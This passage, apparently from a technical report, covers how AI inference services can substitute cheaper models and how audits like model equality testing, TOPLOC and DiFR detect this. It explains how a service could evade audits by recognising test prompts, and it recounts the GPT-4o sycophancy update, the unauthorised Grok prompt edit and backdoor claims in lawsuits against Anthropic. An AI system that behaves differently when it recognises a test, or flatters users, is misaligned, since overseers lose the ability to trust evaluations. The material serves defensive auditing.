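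How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the machine. The AEGIS prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which none of the three attacks targeted. A router's operator who rents a server from Amazon never touches the hardware, so the client relies on Amazon and its data-centre staff. If the same operator ran the design on Intel servers in its own office, it would have both physical access to the machine and the strongest reason to attach such a device.

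### Confidential inference services

Several companies already sell or run services that offer attestation. The table follows Xie and colleagues' comparison.

| Service | What the attestation covers | When the client checks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The whole system that serves the model, matched to published programs and a public log | Before sending the prompt | Hosted by the service |
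| Tinfoil, Privatemode | The whole serving system, matched to builds that others can reproduce | Before sending the prompt | Hosted by the service |
| RedPill, Phala, OpenGradient | The router's program, which may alter requests | After receiving the response | Includes models run by other providers |

Tinfoil, Privatemode and Apple's service protect more of the path than AEGIS does because the model runs inside the attested system, but the client can use only the models the service hosts. If the measurement doesn't include the model's weights, an approved program could load a backdoored checkpoint, so customers should find out whether it does.

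OpenGradient's router gives clients access to outside providers, but an attestation of a program that may rewrite requests cannot show that the provider received what the client sent. If the client checks the attestation only after the response arrives, the check is also too late to protect any secrets in the request.

Developers who want an agent to use Claude have fewer options. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have published a report on confidential inference, but Anthropic describes the technology as under research. One of its main purposes is to protect the model's weights from theft, which would benefit Anthropic even if customers never checked an attestation.

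## Inference services that run a different model from the one sold

Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the name of the one the customer requested. The company that runs the server decides which weights to load, so an agent can be running on the wrong model even when it receives every response exactly as the server sent it. A signature or a protected relay doesn't reveal the substitution because it shows only where a response came from.

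*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely substitutes for the requested model: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a version with extra training, or another company's model. A service can also keep the right weights but, for example, add its own system prompt, raise the temperature, or reduce how much the model may reason before it answers.

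Services usually substitute a different model to save money. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter but 35 gigabytes at half a byte, so the compressed copy can run on fewer or cheaper graphics cards. Switching to a smaller model saves even more. Cai and colleagues also describe a more innocent reason: a service may send requests to a less busy variant when the requested model is overloaded.

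A service can run a different model from the one it sold without any attacker being involved. But suppose a developer chose a strong model to repair failing tests, and checked carefully that it did so without deleting the tests or touching unrelated files. If the service now runs a weaker model, the harness gives that model the same permissions, even though the developer never checked it.

### Comparing a service's answers with a reference

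A customer cannot settle the matter by comparing two answers, because a model often answers the same question differently each time. It is possible, however, to check whether many answers follow the same pattern. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test that later audits have used. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25, and collect ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service.
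2. For each prompt, line up the answers in pairs and find the share of positions at which both have the same token. Let a be the average for two reference answers, b for two answers from the service, and c for one of each. The distance between the two sources is D = a + b − 2c.
3. Shuffle the answers to each prompt between the two groups, so that the labels "reference" and "service" no longer mean anything, and compute D again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
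4. Find the share of shuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the real one. If this share, the p-value, is below a limit chosen in advance, conclude that the two sources differ.

If both sources run the same model with the same settings, an answer from one resembles the other's answers as closely as it resembles its own group's, and D is close to zero. Suppose instead that a is 0.30, b is 0.32 and c is 0.25. Then

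D = 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12.

If only four of the 1,000 shuffles reach 0.12, the p-value is 0.004, and the service fails at a limit of 1%.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of compression and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made). Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints, each of which was a Llama model offered by one of nine companies in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, and 11 of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

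A failed test shows that the answers differ but not why. The service may have compressed the model, used the wrong temperature or run it on unusual software. Cai and colleagues add that even a reputable service running the right model can give answers that differ from the reference.

They also found the test much weaker at detecting compression, a common change. It distinguished smaller models from copies compressed to eight bits per parameter less than 20% of the time. Gao and colleagues' median also covers harsher compression, which may explain part of the gap. Other methods did no better. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from its compressed copy's were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing, and benchmark scores barely changed. Asking a model for its name doesn't reveal compression, because the compressed copy gives the same answer as the original.

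### Unofficial "shadow" APIs

Gao and colleagues audited established companies that host models anyone can download. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines a less regulated market of "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the makers do not sell it, and do not document where they send the requests. (An API is the interface through which a program uses a service.) The researchers found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

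Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds which known model gives the most similar answers. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. On another three, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually different from that model's. When the researchers tried LLMmap on endpoints they had built, it wrongly flagged 3% of those running the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions.

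Some of the mismatches look like overcharging. One service sold GPT-5 at OpenAI's full price, but its answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. On two services, DeepSeek's reasoning model behaved like the non-reasoning version, which is cheaper to run.

The 46% figure is less reliable as a measure of how often services substitute cheaper models, though. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A service would rarely save money that way, and LLMmap may sometimes confuse closely related models. The researchers checked the tool on only three pairs of models, which doesn't rule out such errors.

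Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest loss of accuracy, even though LLMmap matched it to its advertised name on all three services. Its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37% on each service, compared with 83.8% on Google's own. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. One service's Gemini 2.5 Pro also matched its name but scored 40 percentage points below the official version on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Developers therefore need to check a model's performance as well as its identity.

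Safety scores differed in both directions. The researchers sent harmful requests in disguised forms and scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. When the disguise reversed the letters in a request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on Google's own service and 0.67 or 0.68 on the three other services. The lower scores may mean that a weaker model failed to work out the request, not that it was safer. With another disguise, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 on one service and 0.02 on OpenAI's own, a very small difference. Testing an agent through such a service could therefore make it look safer or less safe than it is with the official model.

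### Low prices and hidden prompts

The shadow API tests date from late 2025 and covered models that have since been replaced. Wu and colleagues, who found no injected code in their 2026 study of 20 relays, also checked the quality of the answers. They put 25 questions to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 five times each through the relays and compared the results with those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price differed from the official service on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link with price is only suggestive. In the worst case, a cheap relay's Claude Opus 5 gave the right answer 40.9% of the time, compared with 100% for Anthropic's.

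OpenAI billed one question as 36 input tokens, while three relays billed it as more than 4,400. The extra amount was almost the same at each relay, which would happen if the relay put a long system prompt in front of every question. The relays could also have overstated their token counts. If the prompt exists, an agent that uses one of these relays is following instructions that its developer has never seen.

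When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of the 35 combinations of relay and model had changed from passing to failing or the reverse. One relay that charged the official price passed the tests for GPT-6 Astra in the first round but failed them in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. The relay may have begun sending some of its traffic to an older model, which would explain the inconsistency, but the researchers could not confirm this.

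### Evidence from agent tasks

There is little evidence on agents. All three audits sent single questions and did not run an agent through a task. The closest measurements concern tool calls by Kimi K2, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI and hosted by many other companies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites Moonshot's finding that the tool-calling behaviour of some hosts was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. The check, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, replays the same conversations with the same tools available and compares when the model calls a tool and what the call contains.

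Two sensible tool calls can differ, so a difference in this test is not always a fault. Malformed calls are a clearer sign of one. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, Moonshot's own service made thousands of tool calls, and none broke the required format.

Dishonesty explains at most part of the problem. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot's account of its tests, attributes a significant share of the odd results to hosts that used the wrong settings for choosing tokens. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. Its full checks, which include repairing real software bugs, take about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each, more computing time than most customers would spend checking a supplier.

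Small differences in error rate add up over an agent's many calls. Suppose the original model produces an unusable tool call once in 1,000 calls and the substitute does so once in 100. The chance of completing 200 calls without an unusable one falls from about 82% to about 13%. Many harnesses report the error to the model and let it try again, so these are not failure rates for whole tasks. A well-formed call that does the wrong thing is worse, because the harness will execute it. No published study seems to have measured how often substitution causes such calls.

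### Random diversion and recognised tests

A service does not have to replace the model for every request. If it diverts 10% of requests to a cheaper model at random, each test request has a 90% chance of reaching the right one. The chance that 20 test requests miss every diversion is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12,

or about 12%. With 44 requests, it falls below 1%. An agent that makes 200 calls will almost certainly be affected, since on average the service diverts 20 of them.

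A test exposes the substitution only if a request reaches the cheaper model and the tester can tell that the answer is different. If the service diverts 10% of requests and the tester recognises every diverted answer, the chance that 20 requests reveal nothing is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the tester recognises only half of them, each request has a 5% chance of exposing the service, and the chance that 20 requests reveal nothing rises to 0.95^20, or about 36%.

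Wu and colleagues measured this effect by mixing official answers with answers from cheaper models. Each simulated test used 125 answers, so if 10% of requests were diverted, the sample would almost always include some answers from the substitute model. The table shows how often their test detected the substitution.

| Model sold | Substitute | 10% diverted | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
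| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

Luna is a cheaper model from the same company as Astra, so it is an obvious choice for a service that wants to save money unnoticed. The real detection rates could be lower than these, because the researchers picked questions that the substitutes tended to get wrong. Compressed copies are even harder to detect. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, when 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy, model equality testing flagged the service no more often than it would have flagged an honest one.

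*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test that also estimates what share of requests a service diverts, using the typical answers of 16 known models.

All of these calculations assume that the service treats test requests like any others. Cai and colleagues point out that it could compare each incoming prompt with well-known benchmark questions and send the matches to the genuine model. The diversion rate for tests would then be zero, and the chance of missing every diversion would be

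(1 − 0)^20 = 1.

It remains 1 for 20,000 requests. More testing does not help if none of the tests can reach the substitute.

Agents make it easier for a service to recognise and evade audits. An agent's request usually carries tool definitions and a long history, whereas most audits send one short question, so a service could tell them apart without a list of benchmarks. A developer can make tests harder to recognise by replaying requests from the agent's past work, through the same account and at irregular times. These replays also show whether the model still does the job the developer needs. The developer has to remove passwords and private data from the requests before replaying them.

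### Recomputing part of the work

Someone who has the model's weights can check a single response instead of looking for patterns across many. They feed the prompt and response into a trusted copy of the model and compare its calculations with the service's. This is faster than generating the response because the copy can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one.

A useful check can't require outputs to match exactly, because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, sent to the same model 1,000 times with randomness switched off, produced 80 different outputs. The check has to allow for these rounding differences and still detect a compressed model.

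*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a service ran the model it sold, using a record of some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. Every 32 tokens, the service packs the 128 largest activations from the last layer into a 258-byte record. The researchers chose the largest because rounding affects them least. The checker recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. The check fails if more than 38 differ. Where the exponents match, the checker compares the finer digits and tests the differences against two further limits.

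In the researchers' tests of TOPLOC, legitimate changes to the graphics cards or software never caused more than 28 mismatches. Adding a hidden system prompt caused at least 67, even when the prompt only told the model to praise tacos, and using a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but the researchers set its mismatch limits after studying the same kind of data, so its error rate on unfamiliar hardware could be higher.

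The records are small. If an agent made 200 calls and each response had 1,024 tokens, the records would total about 1.65 megabytes. Storing all the last layer's activations would take about 1.7 gigabytes for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Making the records added about 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters.

TOPLOC has a serious gap, which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. A service could write the response with a small model, run the large model over the finished text once, and record the large model's activations. The record would pass because it shows only that the large model processed the text. Light compression and slight retraining are also hard to detect because they barely change the activations.

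Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. A model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. Many inference engines then add a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and pick the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ.

The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. A checker who knows the seed can recompute every total and find the token v that the trusted copy would have picked. If the service returned token s, the checker computes

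δ = z_v − z_s.

When the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Rounding can change which of two tokens with nearly equal totals is chosen, which gives a small δ. Different weights tend to produce larger values. The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with the range from honest runs.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With false alarms limited to 1%, Token-DiFR could detect a model compressed to four bits per parameter almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect compression of only the model's stored record of the conversation. When the researchers pooled honest runs of one Qwen model from different graphics cards, the method could not reliably detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1. One standard software library differed from the others about as much as a lightly compressed model did, so the researchers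 excluded it from the range of variation they treated as honest for the Qwen model. Someone has to decide how much variation to accept, and a generous limit can let a dishonest service cut costs undetected.

Averaging also detects constant substitution better than occasional diversion. If a service diverts one request in ten to another model, the nine responses from the correct model dilute the evidence from the diverted one. A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs less text because it compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does. It detected four-bit compression from two tokens and required sending 25% to 75% less data than existing methods. But the service must record the activations, and the method cannot show how the service chose its tokens.

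Token-DiFR needs some cooperation too, because the service has to accept a seed from the customer and reveal how it picks tokens. At temperature zero the random term disappears, so anyone with the weights can already check a service at that setting. Here too, a dishonest service could recognise the test and run the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

Customers of Claude or GPT cannot use any of these methods because they do not have the weights. The model's maker could use the methods to check its own servers. A customer who reaches such a model through a reseller can only compare its answers with those of the official service, which may itself change from month to month.

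## Behaviour changes made by the model's own provider

Buying access directly from a model's maker avoids resellers that might substitute a cheaper model. But the maker can still change the model or the servers that run it, and the change can reach every customer within hours. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, someone changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok without permission, and faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse for weeks. The companies' accounts contain no evidence of poisoning by outsiders. The incidents matter for agents because a harness will run a faulty command caused by a provider's mistake as readily as a malicious command.

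### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model sycophantic. It praised users too readily and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes, including a new reward signal, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

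An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the candid answer wins:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, against 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63.

If the main signal's weight drops to 60% and the signals themselves stay the same, the totals become 0.64 and 0.72, so training favours flattery.

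OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so users had the update for roughly four days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though the company did not say how many of them received flattering answers.

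OpenAI's tests had mostly given good results, but none of those required before release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, while some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements look good, and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give feedback.

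OpenAI's account covers conversations, not agents. An agent with the same tendency could do more harm, for example by agreeing with a developer's mistaken plan to delete a database and then carrying it out.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

An edit to Grok's system prompt changed its behaviour without the round of training that GPT-4o's change required. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone modified the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X, according to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat. The new text told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed the problem and that it ended after a few hours.

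xAI did not say how many answers the change had affected, who had made it or how that person had gained such access. Testing had no chance to catch it, because whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to set up a team that would watch for bad answers around the clock, as IT-Online reported. It had blamed an earlier incident on an unauthorised change too. In February, Grok had briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

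xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. In July, it found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, would sometimes search for what xAI or its owner Elon Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to prevent this, and because the prompt was public, Willison (2025) could identify the exact line it had added. However, outsiders cannot check that the server uses the published text.

An insider needs only access and a few sentences to change a model's prompt, whereas editing its weights takes specialised knowledge or help from a capable AI agent. A changed prompt could affect an agent much as a tampered chat template does, because both give the model a high-priority instruction that neither the developer nor the user wrote. Users caught the Grok change quickly because it showed up in public replies to unrelated questions. An instruction that applied only in narrower circumstances,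 such as when an agent was choosing a software package, could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

The third incident came from faults in the systems that run Claude, not from new training or new instructions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate faults, and the table gives their dates on Anthropic's own service.

| Fault | Models affected | Dates in 2025 |
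|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, with the fix fully in place by 16 September |
| Unlikely tokens inserted into answers | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Most likely token sometimes dropped | Haiku 3.5 | Late August to 4 September |
| | Opus 3 (probably) | Late August to 12 September |

The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault more common, and it affected 16% of those requests in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

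If 0.8% of calls had gone wrong independently, a task with 200 calls would have had a

1 − 0.992^200 ≈ 0.80

chance of including at least one. In practice the errors came in clusters, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation tended to follow it. That spared many tasks but gave others a long run of degraded responses.

The second fault could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or obvious syntax errors into code. A chatbot user can ignore a stray character, but the same character in an agent's shell command can change what the command does or make it fail.

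The third fault was the hardest to trace. Different parts of the calculation stored numbers with different precision, so they could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token could then be dropped. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The bug depended on factors such as how many requests a server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

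Anthropic's tests missed the three faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its overall scores hardly changed. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults produced a confusing mixture of complaints. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, about six weeks after the first fault appeared.

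The company switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens and developed tests that better distinguish a working server from a faulty one. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It says it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day, but customers cannot verify this because they cannot inspect the servers.

### What a fixed version fixes

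Developers choose a hosted model by putting its name in the agent's settings. Some names always point to the newest version, so the agent can start using a different model without any change to its code. Other names identify one version. In their 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI and Anthropic offered dated versions for developers who wanted consistent behaviour, and Anthropic stated that a version with a given date did not change. Google said only that its stable models usually did not change, and it promised two weeks' notice by email before moving a "latest" name to a new model.

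A fixed version is the better choice for most agents, because the developer can decide when to switch and test the new model first. It only postpones the change, though, since providers eventually retire old versions. Anthropic's documentation promised at least 60 days' notice. A developer who has downloaded a model can run the same version indefinitely, but a customer of a hosted service relies on the provider to keep serving the same model under that name.

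The name also covers only part of what produces an answer. If q is the agent's request, the response r depends on at least three other things:

r = F(W, s, c; q),

where W stands for the weights, s for any instructions the provider adds, and c for the serving software, hardware and settings. Randomness in the choice of tokens is left out. A fixed version is a promise about W.

The GPT-4o update changed W, so a developer using an older dated version through OpenAI's API would have been protected, unlike ChatGPT's users. The Grok incident changed s, as did OpenAI's emergency repair. The faults at Anthropic changed c, so a developer who had requested an exact version of Sonnet 4 was as exposed as everyone else. Anthropic's repair could also alter behaviour slightly, and the company warned that some customers might need to readjust top-p, a setting that limits which tokens the model can choose.

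Providers cannot reasonably promise never to change s or c, because they have to replace failing hardware, repair security flaws and respond to new kinds of misuse. They could publish a dated record of such changes, as xAI does for Grok's prompts. A developer whose agent suddenly behaved differently could then check whether anything had changed that day.

### Testing after updates

A developer can test for such changes by keeping a set of tasks from the agent's past work and rerunning them whenever the provider announces a new version. The tasks are also worth rerunning on a schedule, even with a fixed version, because none of the three faults in the Claude incident came with a change in the model's name.

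The tests should record what the agent did as well as whether it finished the task. If a model recovers from its mistakes, the share of completed tasks may barely move while the number of failed commands doubles. Unexpected file changes, malformed tool calls, retries and requests for extra permissions can reveal a problem before the completion rate drops.

Developers have to run each task many times, since an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks with the old version and 80% with the new one. A developer needs about 200 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, at the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Detecting a drop from 90% to 88% takes several thousand runs with each version.

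Rare harmful actions are even harder to rule out. If an agent does nothing harmful in n independent test runs, the upper limit on its true rate of harmful runs is about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 1% after 300 runs. An agent that handles 100 tasks a day could pass that test and still do something harmful about once a day. This limit applies only if the tests resemble the agent's real work.

### Staged release and rollback

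Staged release limits the damage from problems that testing misses. The developer gives the new version a small share of real tasks, watches the results, and increases the share only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an agent service handles 10,000 tasks a day and the new version mishandles one in 50. If every task uses it, about 200 go wrong on the first day. If only 1% do, about two go wrong, and the chance that at least one does is

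1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

The developer still has to notice the failure. OpenAI had tried its update on a small group first, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and they did. Anthropic also deploys changes to small groups first, but neither company had a measurement that would have given it reason to stop. For an agent, a useful measure might be how often people reverse its work or how often a permission check blocks a command.

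Rollback means returning to the previous version. With a fixed version, this can be as simple as changing the model name in the settings, provided the old version is still available and the developer has kept the prompts and tool definitions that worked with it. When the fault is in the provider's servers, the customer may have no earlier version to return to and have to wait for the provider to fix it. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o after deciding to do so.

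Access to the same model on a second platform can help developers avoid a provider's faults. Two of the three Claude faults did not affect Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, cloud platforms that also offer Claude. The third, the routing fault, reached at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI, compared with 16% at its peak on Anthropic's own service. A developer with accounts on two platforms could have compared the answers and moved the agent to the platform that was working better. However, a second platform can also receive fixes later, and Bedrock still lacked the routing fix after Anthropic's own service had received it.

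Rolling back a model does not reverse what the agent has already done, such as making payments, deleting files or adding faulty code to a product. Agents that keep notes between tasks can also carry mistakes from the bad version into the good one. A developer therefore needs a log of which version handled each task, backups of anything the agent can change, and a way to clear or restore the agent's stored notes.

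### Whether a vendor can alter a model in use

Two lawsuits in 2026 concerned a provider's power over its own model. In March, the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department argued in part that Anthropic could change Claude or switch it off during military operations.

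Emil Michael, an under secretary in the department, made the claim in a four-page memorandum. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the memorandum in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that it could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

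Anthropic replied that it had no technical means of doing this. It supplies a model to the department or a contractor, and after deployment it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy, or see the prompts the department sends. The copy does not change by itself. A new version has to replace it completely, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it.

Judge Rita Lin accepted this account on 27 August. She found that the government had offered no evidence against it and had backed away from the claim of backdoor access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read the law as targeting covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract, and ruled the designation unlawful.

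On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the opposite way on the second designation, by two votes to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version.

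The majority was also concerned about restrictions built into the model, referring to "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Such restrictions could make a model refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company does not become a supply-chain risk under this law by openly enforcing the limits in its contract (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

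The two rulings disagree less about the technology than their outcomes suggest. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a copy already in use, while the appeals court addressed later versions. A customer who never updates avoids later changes by the vendor but is left with an ageing model.

Lin also noted that the department decides when to deploy a new version, and that it had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that existing tests would find any vulnerabilities. Any testing can miss a backdoor whose trigger never comes up, but the government had audited Anthropic's technology itself and presented no evidence of malicious code from that audit to the court.

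Lin's finding about access depends on where the model runs. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that can intervene while Claude is answering, whereas the government version's monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. Most companies that run agents on Claude use a hosted service, whose operator can change the software and instructions around the model at any time.

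On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree. The case was still open in November.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses poisoning directly, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their protection must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning (attacks on training data) and model poisoning (attacks on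 pre-trained components used in training).

The wording fits a poisoned dataset or a backdoored base model well, but it fits the three incidents of 2025 less well. No outside attacker caused the GPT-4o update or the Claude faults, and xAI's promised remedies suggest that an employee changed Grok. For a high-risk system, the duty to perform consistently would be more relevant to changes like these.

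An AI system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement or operating critical infrastructure. AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, also counts. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can run commands, and the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market bears the main duty, even if it built the system on another company's model.

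These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for regulated products. The 2026 amendments moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the requirements only if their design later changes significantly.
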